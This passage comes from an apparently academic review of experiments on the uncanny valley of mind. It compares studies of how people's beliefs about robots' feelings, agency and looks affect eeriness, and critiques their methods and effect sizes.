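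Ratajczyk's experiment challenges Stein and Ohler's more directly. In Stein and Ohler's, an independent, empathic computer was eerier than people speaking for themselves, while a similar contrast in Ratajczyk's had little or no effect. Ratajczyk's sample was probably large enough to reveal a big effect, but it could have missed a d of 0.4. The results may differ because Stein and Ohler's participants watched two characters confide in each other, while Ratajczyk's were busy playing a game. ZME Science had speculated in its report on the earlier experiment that talking to such characters might be less creepy than watching them. The game also gave the AI little chance to show empathy. Expectation mismatch would also predict a weaker reaction if participants had become used to conversational AI, but neither study appears to have measured expectations.

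Expectations do seem to have influenced how much people liked the character. Participants liked it more when its appearance matched what they thought controlled it (a robot for an AI, a man for a person), though no single pair of groups differed significantly. They also found the mismatched characters' behavior less realistic. On a realism scale from −8 to 8, the man averaged 0.1 when participants thought a person controlled him and −1.9 when they thought an AI did, although he moved and spoke the same way in both cases. A further analysis suggested that this loss of realism explained the lower liking. Yet the mismatch had no significant effect on eeriness (p = .30), which fits poorly with the idea that violated expectations make machines uncanny.

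Stein suggested to Digital Trends that developers could make emotionally aware technology seem distinctively robotic, much as robot designers use cute or cartoonish faces to avoid the original uncanny valley. In Ratajczyk's experiment, an AI seemed more likable as a robot than as a man, but the robot character seemed eerier.

### Stein and MacDorman on improving AI

In a short 2024 comment, *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*, Stein and MacDorman argue that advances in AI have made the uncanny valley of mind a pressing problem. Designers have largely learned to cope with the older uncanny valley of appearance by giving robots and animated characters stylized, childlike features, which don't make a robot any less useful. A humanlike mind is harder to avoid because many developers are trying to build machines that reason, create and respond to people's emotions.

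Stein and MacDorman think that AI is still far from having genuine human emotions, but that ordinary observers may find it unpleasant if a computer merely seems to have feelings or empathize with its user. If so, the problem grows as AI gets better at giving that impression, whether or not it ever feels anything. Ratajczyk's result is a reason for caution about this idea, because people who thought they were talking to an empathic AI were not noticeably more uneasy than people who thought they were talking to a person.

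The forecast also depends on what causes the unease. Stein and MacDorman emphasize a threat to human distinctiveness, which they think common norms and worldviews may encourage, especially in Western societies. They add that the threat is practical as well as symbolic, because machines are taking over jobs. On this explanation, unease should persist or grow as machines acquire more of the abilities people consider special, whereas expectation mismatch implies that it should fade. Stein and MacDorman offer no evidence about how unease changes over time, so their comment doesn't settle which is more likely.

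They end by asking whether we want robots to be tools, toys, workers or companions, and warn that AI may one day become "our equal or even our master." This warning comes close to the subject of machine successors, which their experiments did not cover.

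## Robots described in text and which readers find them eerie

The virtual reality experiments kept a character's looks the same and changed what viewers believed about its mind. A written description can leave looks out altogether. It is also cheap enough to test on several hundred people, which helps researchers estimate how strong the unease is and who feels it. But readers react to a machine they have only imagined, and critics object that this isn't the same as meeting one.

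### Robots that feel, plan or only serve as tools

Gray and Wegner's supercomputer vignettes left open whether a machine that plans is slightly unsettling. *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine* (Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, 2020) examined this question in four online experiments, using short texts about a new generation of robots. In the first experiment, the texts described one robot that could feel, another that could plan ahead and control itself, and a third that was only a tool. Readers found the feeling robot eeriest and the tool least eerie, with the planning robot in between. In the second experiment, readers again found the planning robot eerier than the tool.

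So agency unsettles people, but less than experience does. All three explanations can fit this ranking. People may expect a machine to plan a little but to feel almost nothing, or they may see both abilities as human but be more reluctant to share feeling with machines. A robot that plans could also be slightly harder than a tool to classify as a mere machine.

The difference between the feeling robot and the tool was large, though far smaller than in the 2012 supercomputer experiment. Grundke, Stein and Appel used Appel's data on robots with no particular job to plan their own studies, calculating a d of 1.05 in one paper and 1.08 in another.

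When the text placed the robots in a nursing environment, their mental abilities still affected readers' unease, but less. Expectation mismatch is a natural explanation, because people expect a nurse to care about patients, so a robot that feels may seem less out of place on a ward than in no setting at all. The result is harder to explain by threat to human distinctiveness. People value human feeling in nursing, so a feeling robot should seem more threatening there. But a robot that looks after patients may also seem subordinate, and so less threatening.

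A nursing job also gives the robot an obvious use. *Now you feel it, now you don't* (2016) compared eeriness toward robots with eeriness toward people and reported that a lack of perceived usefulness was the strongest predictor for robots. Readers of a vignette may wonder what a robot's hunger or fear is for, and a job at least partly explains it.

Appel and colleagues also varied the robot's gender, which did not change how much its mental abilities mattered. They found some evidence that the effect varied nonlinearly with readers' age. Grundke (2023) reports in *Head and Heart* that other researchers have since found the same ranking for smart speakers and autonomous cars, so it doesn't seem to depend on imagining a humanoid body.

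### Ellix in Germany and the United States

In 2024, Grundke and colleagues published two larger, preregistered experiments. All participants read about Ellix, a social robot with arms, hands and more than 100 sensors. In one version, Ellix had self-control, morality and memory, could plan ahead and act independently, and had algorithms that made hunger, fear, pain and pleasure "truly sentient to it." In the other version, Ellix followed its programming and could neither learn nor make complex decisions on its own.

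The German participants came from chat groups and social media and averaged about 30 years old. The American participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and were selected to resemble the population in age, sex and ethnicity. They averaged about 47 years old. Both groups answered Gray and Wegner's three unease questions, this time on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Germany (N = 391) | United States (N = 617) |
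|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind, Ellix with a mind | 5.36 | 4.77 |
| Perceived mind, Ellix as a tool | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| Eeriness, Ellix with a mind | 3.38 | 3.78 |
| Eeriness, Ellix as a tool | 1.91 | 2.40 |
| Effect size d for eeriness | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Variation in eeriness explained by the text | 20% | 12% |

The result held in two countries, two languages and two quite different age groups, which makes it one of the firmer findings in this research. Small samples are unlikely to explain it, though they could explain the 2012 result.

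The feeling was too mild to call revulsion, though. Even the Ellix with a mind averaged below 4, the midpoint of the scale, in both countries. Responses also varied widely. Among Americans who read about the Ellix with a mind, the standard deviation was 1.94, so some readers must have been very uneasy and others hardly at all. As in the earlier experiments, nobody asked these readers about machine successors.

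Gray and Wegner's feeling supercomputer scored 57 percent of the way up its 5-point scale. Ellix scored 40 percent of the way up in Germany and 46 percent in the United States. The machines, texts and readers all differed, so the comparison can't support the conclusion that people have become used to the idea of feeling machines, which expectation mismatch would predict.

### What else the two texts changed

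Grundke and colleagues deliberately gave the more advanced Ellix both agency and experience, so their experiments can't show which of the two made people uneasy. Experience probably contributed more, judging by Appel and colleagues' ranking, but that is an inference from other texts.

The two versions also differed in more than their mental abilities, which is a more serious problem. The tool version explained that Ellix obeyed people, helped them with repetitive tasks and used its sensors to avoid bumping into anyone. The version with a mind left all of this out and added that the system became "smarter with each use." A reader with no objection to robots having feelings could still prefer the tool version because it obeys people and avoids bumping into them.

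So the gap of about 1.4 points reflects reactions to the robot's independence, self-improvement and less obvious use, as well as to its ability to feel. Loss of control could explain much of the gap without any of the three explanations. A fairer comparison would describe two equally obedient and useful robots, only one of which can feel.

The researchers also excluded 33 Germans and 50 Americans who could not correctly say which version of Ellix they had read about. This common practice removes people who weren't paying attention, but excluding people after they have read a text can undo some of the benefit of random assignment, because one text may be easier to misremember or harder to believe. The exclusions could have distorted these results only slightly. If the excluded readers had found both versions equally eerie, including them would reduce the German gap from 1.47 points to about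 1.36, and the American gap from 1.38 to about 1.28.

### Which readers were more uneasy

Before reading about Ellix, participants filled in questionnaires on four traits. A trait can make people more uneasy about robots in general, but it suggests a particular sensitivity to machines with minds only if it widens the gap between their reactions to the two versions of Ellix.

The table shows that gap for people one standard deviation below and above the average on each trait. The figures for the last two traits are calculated from Grundke and colleagues' published regression coefficients. Only the differences for the first two traits are statistically significant.

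| Trait | Germany, low scorers | Germany, high scorers | US, low scorers | US, high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes toward robots | 1.07 | 1.96 | 1.10 | 1.63 |
| Affinity for technology | 2.00 | 0.97 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Monotheistic religiosity | 1.44 | 1.56 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Tendency to anthropomorphize | 1.73 | 1.21 | 1.65 | 1.09 |

Readers with high trait scores and readers with low ones both found the Ellix with a mind eerier than the tool, but how much eerier depended on their scores.

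People with negative attitudes toward robots were more uneasy about both versions of the robot, especially the one with a mind. In the United States, these attitudes explained a further 28 percent of the variation in unease, more than twice as much as whether the robot was described as having a mind. In Germany, the attitudes and the description each explained about 20 percent.

That is less surprising than it sounds, because the attitude questionnaire partly measures the same unease that the researchers wanted to predict. It asks about robots' social influence and displays of emotion, and one of its statements predicts that robots will dominate society. Answering it first may also have made some people wary before they read about Ellix.

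Affinity for technology means enjoying the details of technical systems. In Germany, people who scored high on it showed about half the gap of people who scored low, and the trait made almost no difference to how they felt about the tool. Technology enthusiasts may expect more of machines and so be less surprised by a robot with a mind, which would support expectation mismatch. But they may instead be less afraid of losing control over a machine, and the researchers didn't measure expectations. The trait also correlates with attitudes toward robots (−.47 in Germany and −.32 in the United States). Since Grundke and colleagues analyzed each trait separately, the two significant results may partly reflect the same effect.

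Religiosity did not significantly change the gap in unease between the two versions of Ellix in either Germany or the United States. Of the traits, it bears most directly on Stein and Ohler's suggestion that sophisticated machines threaten human distinctiveness by challenging humanity's position as the "pride of creation." If they are right, people who firmly believe that God gave humans a special place should be particularly disturbed by the Ellix with a mind. More religious Germans were slightly more uneasy about both versions (a correlation of .15), but religiosity had no significant effect in the United States.

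The questionnaire actually measured religious fundamentalism. Many believers would reject one of its statements, that God has given humanity an unfailing guide to salvation. Average agreement was 2.03 out of 7 in Germany and 2.87 in the United States, so the samples included few strict believers. Grundke and colleagues decline to draw any conclusion about the trait.

That seems slightly too cautious. Given the standard errors, one standard deviation of extra religiosity is unlikely to widen the gap by more than about 0.35 points in Germany or 0.20 in the United States, so a large effect is improbable, at least among people like the participants. This counts a little against the religious version of the threat explanation. It doesn't count against the secular version, because someone can think humans are unique without believing that God made them so.

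The researchers expected people who tend to anthropomorphize, or see human qualities in things, to be less troubled by a robot with a mind. They measured this tendency with questions such as how much free will a car has. Neither experiment found a significant effect (p = .080 and p = .056), so the researchers rejected the hypothesis but suggested that an effect might still exist.

They were probably right to keep the question open. The two estimates for anthropomorphizing are almost identical, and in the United States the trait changed the gap about as much as negative attitudes did. The result for attitudes was significant because attitudes explained much of the variation, which made the estimate more precise. Pooling the two estimates for anthropomorphizing gives a p-value of around .01, although a calculation made after seeing the results deserves less trust than a planned one.

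Grundke and colleagues suggest that a feeling robot violates fewer expectations for people who are used to thinking of objects as having minds. If this fully explained the results, the main change should be in reactions to the robot with a mind. The coefficients only partly support their explanation. In Germany, people who anthropomorphized more were hardly less uneasy about the Ellix with a mind. The gap between the two robots narrowed because these people were more uneasy about the tool, perhaps suspecting that it had a bit of a mind too. In the United States, the gap narrowed both because they were less uneasy about the robot with a mind and because they were more uneasy about the tool.

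### Robots that read thoughts and emotions

A machine can also be unsettling because of what it can detect about other minds. In two earlier experiments reported in *Mind-Reading Machines*, Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022) gave American readers a different description of Ellix, in which the robot analyzed people's faces, voices and movements. In one version it could detect people's thoughts, such as whether they knew the answer to a question, and in another it could detect their feelings, such as whether answering made them anxious.

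Participants found a robot that reads thoughts eerier than one that reads emotions. In the first experiment, which had 335 participants, the thought reader's eeriness averaged 4.01 out of 7, compared with 3.37 for the emotion reader (d = 0.35). In the second, with 536 participants, the averages were 4.08 and 3.38 (d = 0.37). This reverses the usual order, in which a robot that has emotions is eerier than one that plans.

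Grundke and colleagues had predicted this because people are used to others reading their emotions, and learn to control what they show, but aren't used to having their thoughts read. This explanation resembles expectation mismatch. Privacy explains the result just as well, since a thought is easier to hide than a feeling and exposing it might do more harm. The experiments didn't measure familiarity or worries about privacy, so they can't separate the two explanations.

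The first experiment included a questionnaire on concerns about human identity, on which the three groups did not differ significantly (p = .28). The version of Ellix that read thoughts averaged 3.05, the one that read emotions 2.73, and the one that detected neither 3.00. If Ellix threatened human distinctiveness, we would expect a clearer difference, because no human can read thoughts. However, with roughly 100 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small difference, and the questionnaire mixed concerns about identity with general repulsion.

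The third version was meant to be an ordinary tool for daily life, but it still watched people's irises, expressions, voices and posture. Its average eeriness was 3.50, no lower than the emotion reader's. That was slightly higher than the score German readers later gave the Ellix that could feel pain and fear, and much higher than the score readers in either country gave the obedient tool. The comparison is rough because the samples were different, but it suggests that a robot can become this unsettling just by watching people closely, and that machines without minds can also score about 3.4.

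The second experiment also tested six broad personality traits. Agreeable people were less uneasy about both robots. People low in conscientiousness rated the thought-reading robot 1.11 points eerier than the emotion-reading one, but among highly conscientious people the difference was only 0.16 points and not significant. Grundke and colleagues had not predicted this interaction, and it was the only one of the six they tested to reach significance (p = .014), so it may well be due to chance.

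### When people watch the robot fail

Participants who saw a robot on video did not show the usual aversion to robots with minds. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2023) tested whether sympathy could make people like such robots more. In its first experiment, 559 Americans read that a robot either could think and feel or was only a tool. They then watched a 50-second video of Atlas, a faceless humanoid built by Boston Dynamics. Some saw it stacking boxes, while others saw a man with a hockey stick push a box out of its reach and finally knock the robot over.

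Reading that Atlas had a mind made almost no difference to how much people liked it when they saw it stacking boxes. The two versions scored 3.71 and 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 5, although the researchers had expected people to like the robot with a mind less. In a second experiment, with 396 people, a narrator described the robot during the video so that viewers couldn't overlook the description, and people liked the robot with a mind more (3.61 against 3.38, d of about 0.27). A separate group of 423 people confirmed that the videos conveyed the difference, rating the mental abilities of the robot with a mind at 4.31 out of 7 and those of the robot described as a tool at 2.03.

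These experiments measured liking rather than eeriness, so they don't directly contradict the vignette results. The video may also have made the description hard to believe, since Atlas did nothing that required feelings. And the second experiment presented the robot that had a mind as a sophisticated co-worker, which gave it a purpose, as the nursing setting had for Appel's robots. But if describing a robot as having a mind caused strong, general dislike, some of that dislike should have appeared in these experiments.

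The attack on Atlas had two opposite effects on how much people liked the robot. People felt more empathy for it when the man knocked it over, and those who felt more empathy liked it more. But when the researchers statistically held empathy constant, people liked the attacked robot less than the one that wasn't attacked. Grundke and colleagues suggest that Atlas seemed incompetent because it couldn't finish its task and, at 89 kilograms, might hurt someone if it fell. Grundke later wrote more firmly that the aversion arose from the robot's "attributed incompetence and failure."

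The data do not establish that people liked the attacked robot less because it seemed incompetent. Neither experiment measured how competent people thought Atlas was. Without the adjustment for empathy, people liked the attacked robot slightly more in the first experiment (3.84 against 3.70), and in the second the difference was not significant (3.42 against 3.56). The dislike appears only after the adjustment, which could have created it. If two people report the same empathy, but one saw Atlas knocked down and the other saw it stacking boxes, the second probably felt warmly toward it to begin with, having had no particular reason to feel sorry for it. Comparing the two would make the attacked robot look less likable even if nobody thought it incompetent.

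The idea that usefulness matters has better support elsewhere, including the 2016 finding about eeriness and Grundke's later work. In a laboratory experiment with 104 people and the robot NAO, and an online one with 589 people and a simulated AI, Grundke found that people felt their status threatened when a machine could do job-relevant tasks better than they could. This personal threat differs from a threat to what makes humans distinctive as a group. Contrary to Grundke's prediction, people who felt more threatened were also more willing to work with the machine. Perceived usefulness was the strongest predictor of that willingness and also helped explain the threat, so people may have felt most threatened by the machines they most wanted to use.

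## Experiments that dispute whether perceived minds cause the unease

Gray and Wegner argued that people are unsettled by the idea of a machine with feelings, and that humanlike robots look creepy because their faces suggest feelings. The experiments with written descriptions support the first claim but provide little evidence about the second, because participants saw no faces. Karl MacDorman, who helped translate Mori's essay into English, disputed the second claim in *Does mind perception explain the uncanny valley?* (2024).

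### Robots that people see and robots that they imagine

MacDorman reanalyzed ten experiments and found that people rated machines described as able to feel as much less eerie when they could see them than when they only read about them. This is hard to reconcile with Gray and Wegner's claim that a robot's humanlike looks disturb people by suggesting that it has feelings. If that were so, a robot that looks humanlike and is also described as having feelings should be at least as eerie as one that people only read about.

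The comparison has a weakness, though, because participants were not randomly assigned to the ten experiments, which could differ in their machines, texts and participants as well as in whether the machine was visible. Seeing a robot can also make its description harder to believe, as may have happened when Grundke's participants watched Atlas stacking boxes. In that case, perceived feelings could still cause unease, but the viewers would have perceived fewer of them. Readers with no picture may also imagine something worse than any robot a laboratory could show them, perhaps one from a film.

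MacDorman's own experiment avoids these problems because everyone saw the same robots. He had people read and write essays that led some of them to believe more in machine sentience and others to believe in it less. If seeing feelings in a robot makes it creepy, the people who believed more should have found the robots eerier, but they did not.

Gray and Wegner could reply that, on their account, the unease also depends on thinking that machines can't feel. Someone who comes to believe in machine sentience may see more feeling in a robot but also be less surprised by it, and the two changes could cancel out. But this reply makes the theory compatible with almost any result of changing people's beliefs, unless researchers separately measure what people expect of machines and what they see in a particular robot.

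MacDorman distinguishes unease caused by seeing a robot from unease caused by an idea. The first is a response to something visible, such as a flaw in a humanlike face, and a change of belief should do little to remove it. Someone can be certain that a wax figure feels nothing and still find it creepy. The second depends on what a person believes about a machine, so it can arise with no machine in view and should change when the belief does.

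MacDorman denies that the uncanny valley of mind explains Mori's valley, but his challenge leaves the idea itself largely intact. He accepts that it matters for AI that has no body. In their comment from the same year, Stein and MacDorman write that people like or dislike a robot mainly because of its looks but also react to the mental abilities it seems to have, and they apply this to systems such as ChatGPT.

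### Forty scenes with a robot

Most of the experiments so far told people what a machine could feel. In *Now you feel it, now you don’t*, Quadflieg, Ul-Haq and Mavridis let people judge this for themselves. They showed 155 people of 42 nationalities 40 pictures of the same type of robot with a person. In some pictures the robot did something practical, such as giving directions, and in others something affectionate, such as giving a hug. People rated the robot in each picture from 1 to 7 on how intelligent, capable of emotion and eerie it seemed, among other things.

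Robots seemed eerier the less intelligent and the less emotional people thought they were. Gray and Wegner's theory predicts the opposite for emotion. The link with emotion was weak (a coefficient of .07, against .19 for intelligence) and disappeared when the researchers controlled for how animate and humanlike each robot looked.

Even this weak link may have come from the wording of the scale, which ran from "reassuring" to "eerie." A robot hugging someone looks reassuring whether or not anyone thinks it has feelings. In a laboratory study in Abu Dhabi, Quadflieg and colleagues had 106 people rate only eeriness, with a definition of the word on display. The participants saw 20 of the robot scenes and 20 matching scenes with two people. Perceived emotion had no significant link with how eerie they rated the robots.

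The people in the pictures seemed eerier the less capable of emotion they looked. Gray and Wegner had predicted this and had found it with a single man described in a vignette. The picture study therefore supports their theory about unfeeling humans but not about feeling machines.

The believability ratings weigh against expectation mismatch as an explanation. In the online study, robots that seemed more emotional were less believable, but they were also more likable and no eerier. Emotional robots apparently violated people's expectations without disturbing them. The link between emotion and believability did not reappear in the laboratory, however, and Quadflieg and colleagues call their evidence on expectations inconclusive. They suggest that a mismatch between a robot's abilities and its role matters more, citing an experiment by Waytz and Norton in which people found a robot with emotions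 less eerie as a social worker than as a data analyst. Appel's weaker effect for nursing robots is consistent with this.

The raters also probably didn't believe these robots could feel. On average they placed the robots on the emotional side of the scale's midpoint, whereas the people Ladak surveyed thought AI systems could feel very little. Perhaps the raters were judging the part the robot played in the scene, as someone might call a cartoon character sad. If so, the study shows that a robot in an affectionate scene isn't especially eerie, which is compatible with Gray and Wegner's theory because that theory concerns robots that people believe have real feelings.

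### A robot head that smiles or only blinks

In *Overcoming the Uncanny Valley*, Koschate, Potter and colleagues similarly distinguish having an emotion from showing one. They used Jules, a very humanlike robot head with artificial skin, eyebrows and hair. Each of 44 people sat opposite Jules and told it two short stories, one about a success and one about a failure in the life of someone they knew. Jules smiled at the success and looked sad at the failure for half of the people, and only blinked for the rest. An experimenter behind a screen triggered the reactions.

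Jules was rated less uncanny when it showed emotion (an average of 4.22 out of 7) than when it only blinked (4.73; d = 0.60). The result is fragile because it was significant with an adjustment for age (p = .048) but, judging by the published averages, would have just missed significance without it. Even when it showed emotion, Jules scored slightly above the midpoint for uncanniness.

Koschate and colleagues think that humanlike robots remind people of death because they look alive but don't respond as living people do. They gave participants word fragments to complete, six of which could become either a word about death or a harmless one, such as "coffin" or "coffee." People who had met the blinking Jules wrote an average of 4.27 death words, compared with 0.95 for those who had met the emotional Jules. In another test, conducted online with 95 people, a photograph of Jules prompted 3.97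 death words, compared with 1.94 for the faceless, helmeted ASIMO and 1.00 for the cartoonish Pepper.

The difference in death thoughts between the two versions of Jules is implausibly large (d = 4.12), and the mediation analysis based on it is hard to accept. By its estimate, the drop in death thoughts lowered uncanniness by 1.19 points, more than twice the total difference in uncanniness between the groups. For that to be true, showing emotion would have to raise uncanniness by about 0.7 points in some other way. More likely, the analysis could not separate the effect of the robot's expression from that of the death thoughts, because the expression almost completely determined the death thoughts.

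The effect of the smile itself is easy to reconcile with Gray and Wegner. A face as human as Jules's leads people to expect human reactions, and a face that only blinks at a sad story does not give them. Koschate and colleagues explain their result as this kind of expectation mismatch. They predict that a robot known to have feelings but unable to show them would be more uncanny. They did not test this prediction or report ratings of whether people thought Jules could feel.

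Their result is harder to reconcile with Stein and Ohler's, in which a computer that sympathized on its own was eerier than one that followed a script. Jules also appeared to sympathize, and this made it seem less uncanny. But Stein and Ohler changed only what viewers believed, while Koschate and colleagues changed the behavior and didn't tell people what produced it. A sympathetic face may put people at ease as long as they don't wonder whether the machine's sympathy is real.

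### A mind first seen and then withdrawn

The dehumanization hypothesis is a more direct rival to Gray and Wegner's account. It proposes that people automatically attribute a mind to a face, then stop doing so when they notice that the face is artificial. On this view, an android is uncanny because viewers stop perceiving a mind in it, whereas Gray and Wegner attribute the unease to perceiving one.

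Wang, Cheong and colleagues (2020), in *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, tested this by varying how long people saw a face. They showed 58 students the faces of 19 humans, 25 androids and 13 mechanical-looking robots for a tenth of a second, then half a second, then a full second. The students rated how alive each face looked, from 1 to 6.

| Type of face | 0.1 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |
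|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.07 | 4.90 | 4.93 |
| Android | 3.14 | 2.44 | 2.37 |
| Mechanical-looking robot | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Only the androids looked significantly less alive when people viewed them for longer. Wang and colleagues argue that Gray and Wegner's theory implies the reverse, because viewers would at first take an android for a lifeless object and only gradually see a mind in it. But Gray and Wegner don't claim that seeing a mind in an android takes time. They could accept that people see a mind at once and feel uneasy because they know it shouldn't be there.

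The drop also has a simpler explanation. In a tenth of a second, a viewer can easily mistake an android for a person, so some androids get high ratings at first. With more time, the viewer corrects the mistake and the ratings fall. Mechanical robots are never mistaken for people, so their ratings wouldn't fall for this reason. The drop would then reflect people getting better at telling androids from humans, which may not be what disturbs them.

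To connect unease with the drop in how alive the androids looked over time, Wang and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 22 students in each. The students first rated the ordinary faces, now in gray. In a later round, each face appeared normally for a tenth of a second and then changed to a filtered version that kept only its fine detail or only its coarse shapes. In this round the androids did not look less alive with time, and their average uncanniness rating fell from 4.39 to 3.99 out of 6 with fine detail and from 4.07 to 3.83 with coarse shapes.

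The order of the rounds undermines this evidence. When the faces appeared for only a tenth of a second, nothing was filtered in either round, so the students rated identical pictures twice. In the fine-detail experiment, they rated the androids 3.46 for looking alive in the first round but only 2.69 in the second, presumably because they now knew which faces were artificial. The drop over time therefore vanished mainly because the ratings started lower, since the filter raised the final rating only from 2.65 to 2.97. Familiarity could also have reduced the uncanniness, although the other two types of face showed no significant reduction.

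Evidence about timing from other laboratories doesn't settle whether the unease comes from noticing a mind in the face or from ceasing to see one there. *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* reports the effect after a shorter exposure than Wang and colleagues used, but viewers go on thinking about a face after it disappears. In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*, Fitzpatrick, Byrne and colleagues (2025) could tell from brain activity whether someone was looking at a real or an artificial face about 100 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and again at about 600 milliseconds. They attribute the early difference to simple features of the images and think the later one may correspond to the unease. That would give viewers enough time for either process before the unease began.

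Wang and colleagues also asked whether faces looked alive, not whether they looked capable of feeling. These judgments can differ, since hardly anyone thinks a living beetle has a rich emotional life.

### Telling people that robots cannot feel

Yam, Bigman and Gray (2021), in *Reducing the uncanny valley by dehumanizing humanoid robots*, found that encouraging people to stop attributing a mind to a robot reduced their unease. If withdrawing a mind from the robot caused the unease, this should have increased it. Gray also co-wrote the Gray and Wegner study, which used the same robot, Kaspar.

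Their main online experiment had 782 American participants. Half first read that robots lack "the most essential of human qualities," the ability to feel, and are only "cold silicon circuits," while the other half read nothing. Everyone then watched 12 seconds of Kaspar, with either its humanlike face or a mechanical appearance, and answered Gray and Wegner's three unease questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

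Yam and colleagues repeated the experiment at the Henn na Hotel in Sasebo, Japan, where robots do most of the work. A research assistant greeted 349 guests and told half of them that robots cannot feel. The guests then checked in with a humanoid or a non-humanoid robot receptionist and filled in the questionnaire. The table's uncanniness scores for non-humanoid robots are calculated from the published overall averages.

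| Robot and message | Perceived experience, video | Uncanniness, video | Perceived experience, hotel | Uncanniness, hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, no message about feelings | 2.39 | 2.90 | 2.84 | 3.93 |
| Humanoid, "robots cannot feel" | 1.58 | 2.27 | 2.12 | 3.14 |
| Non-humanoid, no message about feelings | 1.86 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 3.03 |
| Non-humanoid, "robots cannot feel" | 1.46 | 1.75 | 1.70 | 3.10 |

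The message made humanoid robots less uncanny in both places (d of about 0.5 in each) and had no significant effect on the other robots. This is important evidence against the strongest version of MacDorman's view, because people could see the robots and only the message changed. It also extends the finding beyond vignettes and American websites to people who needed a room and were standing in front of a machine.

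Yam and colleagues admit that some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The message was heavy-handed, and the questions came soon after it. The hotel results make this explanation somewhat less likely. Guests eager to please would probably have lowered their ratings of both receptionists, but the non-humanoid one's rating did not fall, even though a score of about 3 left plenty of room for it to do so.

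A bigger problem is that the message did more than deny that robots have feelings. It told people that robots lack what is most human, which might relieve a threat to human distinctiveness. It also classed robots as machines, and Yam and colleagues accept that it may have worked by making the robots easier to classify. At the hotel, it added that the robots were "merely means to enhance our hotel's operation," which reminded guests that the robots were useful, and usefulness was the best predictor of low eeriness for Quadflieg's robots. The comparison groups were given no message in its place, so the experiments can't show which part mattered.

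The published mediation figures suggest that the drop in perceived experience explains only part of the drop in uncanniness. In the video experiment, each additional point of perceived experience went with about 0.26 more points of uncanniness. The message lowered perceived experience in the humanoid Kaspar by 0.81 points, which would account for a drop in uncanniness of roughly 0.2 points, a third of the actual 0.63. The same calculation for the hotel also gives about a third. These figures are correlational, so the true share may be smaller.

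Looks still mattered to people who had read that robots feel nothing. They found Kaspar about half a point more uncanny with a face than without one, roughly half the usual gap. At the hotel, the gap nearly disappeared. Perhaps guests with a practical task cared less about the receptionist's looks once they knew what it was for, but the two pairs of robots are too different for a firm comparison.

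Yam and colleagues also asked 299 Americans how readily they see minds in things, for example whether they think the average mountain has free will, before showing them Kaspar. People who tend to see minds in things found the robot slightly more uncanny (a standardized coefficient of .13). In Grundke's experiments, such people tended to react less to the description of a mind. But nobody had told Yam's participants anything about Kaspar's mind, so those who tend to see minds in things would have seen more of a mind in Kaspar and felt more uneasy about it.

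The message significantly affected the hotel guests' unease, but not their satisfaction with the receptionist (p = .60). Evidently, making people less uneasy about a machine need not make them more pleased with its service. The guests were not asked about machine successors, and inferring their opinion of those from their unease would be a much larger leap.

### Which results still conflict

Yam's results seem to contradict the dehumanization hypothesis, but the two can partly be reconciled. People who know in advance that a robot feels nothing may never attribute a mind to it, and so have none to withdraw. However, the hypothesis does not easily explain why, in all three of Yam's studies, people who still saw feelings in the robot after watching or meeting it tended to be the most unnerved, with correlations between .31 and .35. If robots became uncanny when people stopped seeing a mind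 in them, we would expect those people to be the most uneasy.

Those correlations also seem to contradict Quadflieg's, which were slightly negative or absent. But Yam and colleagues compared people who saw the same robot or one of two robots, while Quadflieg and colleagues mainly compared scenes that the same person rated. People who readily see feelings in machines could be more uneasy than others and still be less uneasy about a robot giving a hug than about one giving directions.

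Yam and colleagues' results conflict with MacDorman's. Both studies changed what people believed about machine feelings and then showed them robots, but only Yam and colleagues found that the belief affected unease. The extra content in Yam's message or participants' wish to please the researchers could explain the difference. MacDorman's participants may also have changed their minds about machines in general without seeing more feeling in the particular robots he showed them. A better experiment would give both groups texts of the same length, only one of which denied that machines have feelings, and would ask about unease a day later, a delay Yam and colleagues also recommend.

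Until someone runs that experiment, the most likely reading is that looks cause most of the unease about robots that people can see, and that beliefs about the robots' feelings add a smaller amount. MacDorman's result is a problem for Gray and Wegner's theory and also for the theory that robots are eerie because they threaten human distinctiveness. People who have come to believe in machine sentience have more reason to doubt that humans are special, so under the second theory they should also have found the robots eerier, but they did not.

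## Experiments on threat to human distinctiveness

The idea that humanlike machines threaten human distinctiveness comes from research on how human groups see one another. According to social identity theory, people want their groups to be different from other groups, partly because they understand their group by comparing it with others. When another group becomes too similar, they often respond by stressing differences that favor their own group.

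People react especially harshly to impostors, such as a supposed vegetarian who eats meat. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, apply this idea to robots. If an android can pass for a person, looking human no longer proves that someone is human, even though the android doesn't choose to deceive anyone. On this account, people should object most to the robots that look most human, because those robots blur the line between people and machines.

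### Robots that could pass for people

In the first of two studies, 182 Italians looked at photographs of a mechanical robot, a humanoid or an android. The mechanical robots included a snake-like machine and a wheeled one. The humanoids were human-shaped but, unlike the androids, had visible machinery. Participants rated four statements from 1 to 7: that the robot lessened the value of human existence, that it could damage relations between people, that someone could easily use it for evil, and that it would soon control humans. The average of the four ratings was the score for damage to humans.

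In the second study, 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, rated all three kinds of robot. They also rated how much each kind blurred the boundary between humans and machines. The average blurring rating was 4.47 for androids, 2.72 for humanoids and 1.73 for mechanical robots.

In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) repeated the second study with three groups of students at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using new pictures for the last group. The table gives the average damage scores from all five studies.

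| Participants | Mechanical robots | Humanoids | Androids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 182 people who each saw one kind of robot | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Italy, 51 students | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
| Netherlands, 55 students | 2.02 | 2.56 | 4.12 |
| Netherlands, 60 students | 1.97 | 2.60 | 4.03 |
| Netherlands, 67 students, new pictures | 2.11 | 2.60 | 4.57 |

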